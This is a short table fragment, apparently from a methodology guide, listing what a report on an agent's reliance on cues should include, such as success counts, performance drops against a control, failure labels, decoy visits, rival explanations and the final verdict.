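| Success | Counts in every condition, and seeds lost and gained |
| Size of the fall | The drop in points and its excess over the control's, with intervals; the retention ratio; the chance-corrected change where chance matters |
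| Failures | Counts for every label in every condition, including invalid episodes, with the rules, the thresholds and the agreement between raters |
| Successes | How many visited the decoy first, and how many occurred with the goal hidden |
| Rival explanations | The result that counts against each one, and any that remain open |
| Other cues | Every cue the tester tried, including those that had no effect |
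| Verdict | Heavy reliance, partial reliance, no reliance large enough to matter, fragile for unclear reasons, or not testable; and the agent and changes to which this applies |
| Materials | Code, seeds and recordings of the episodes |
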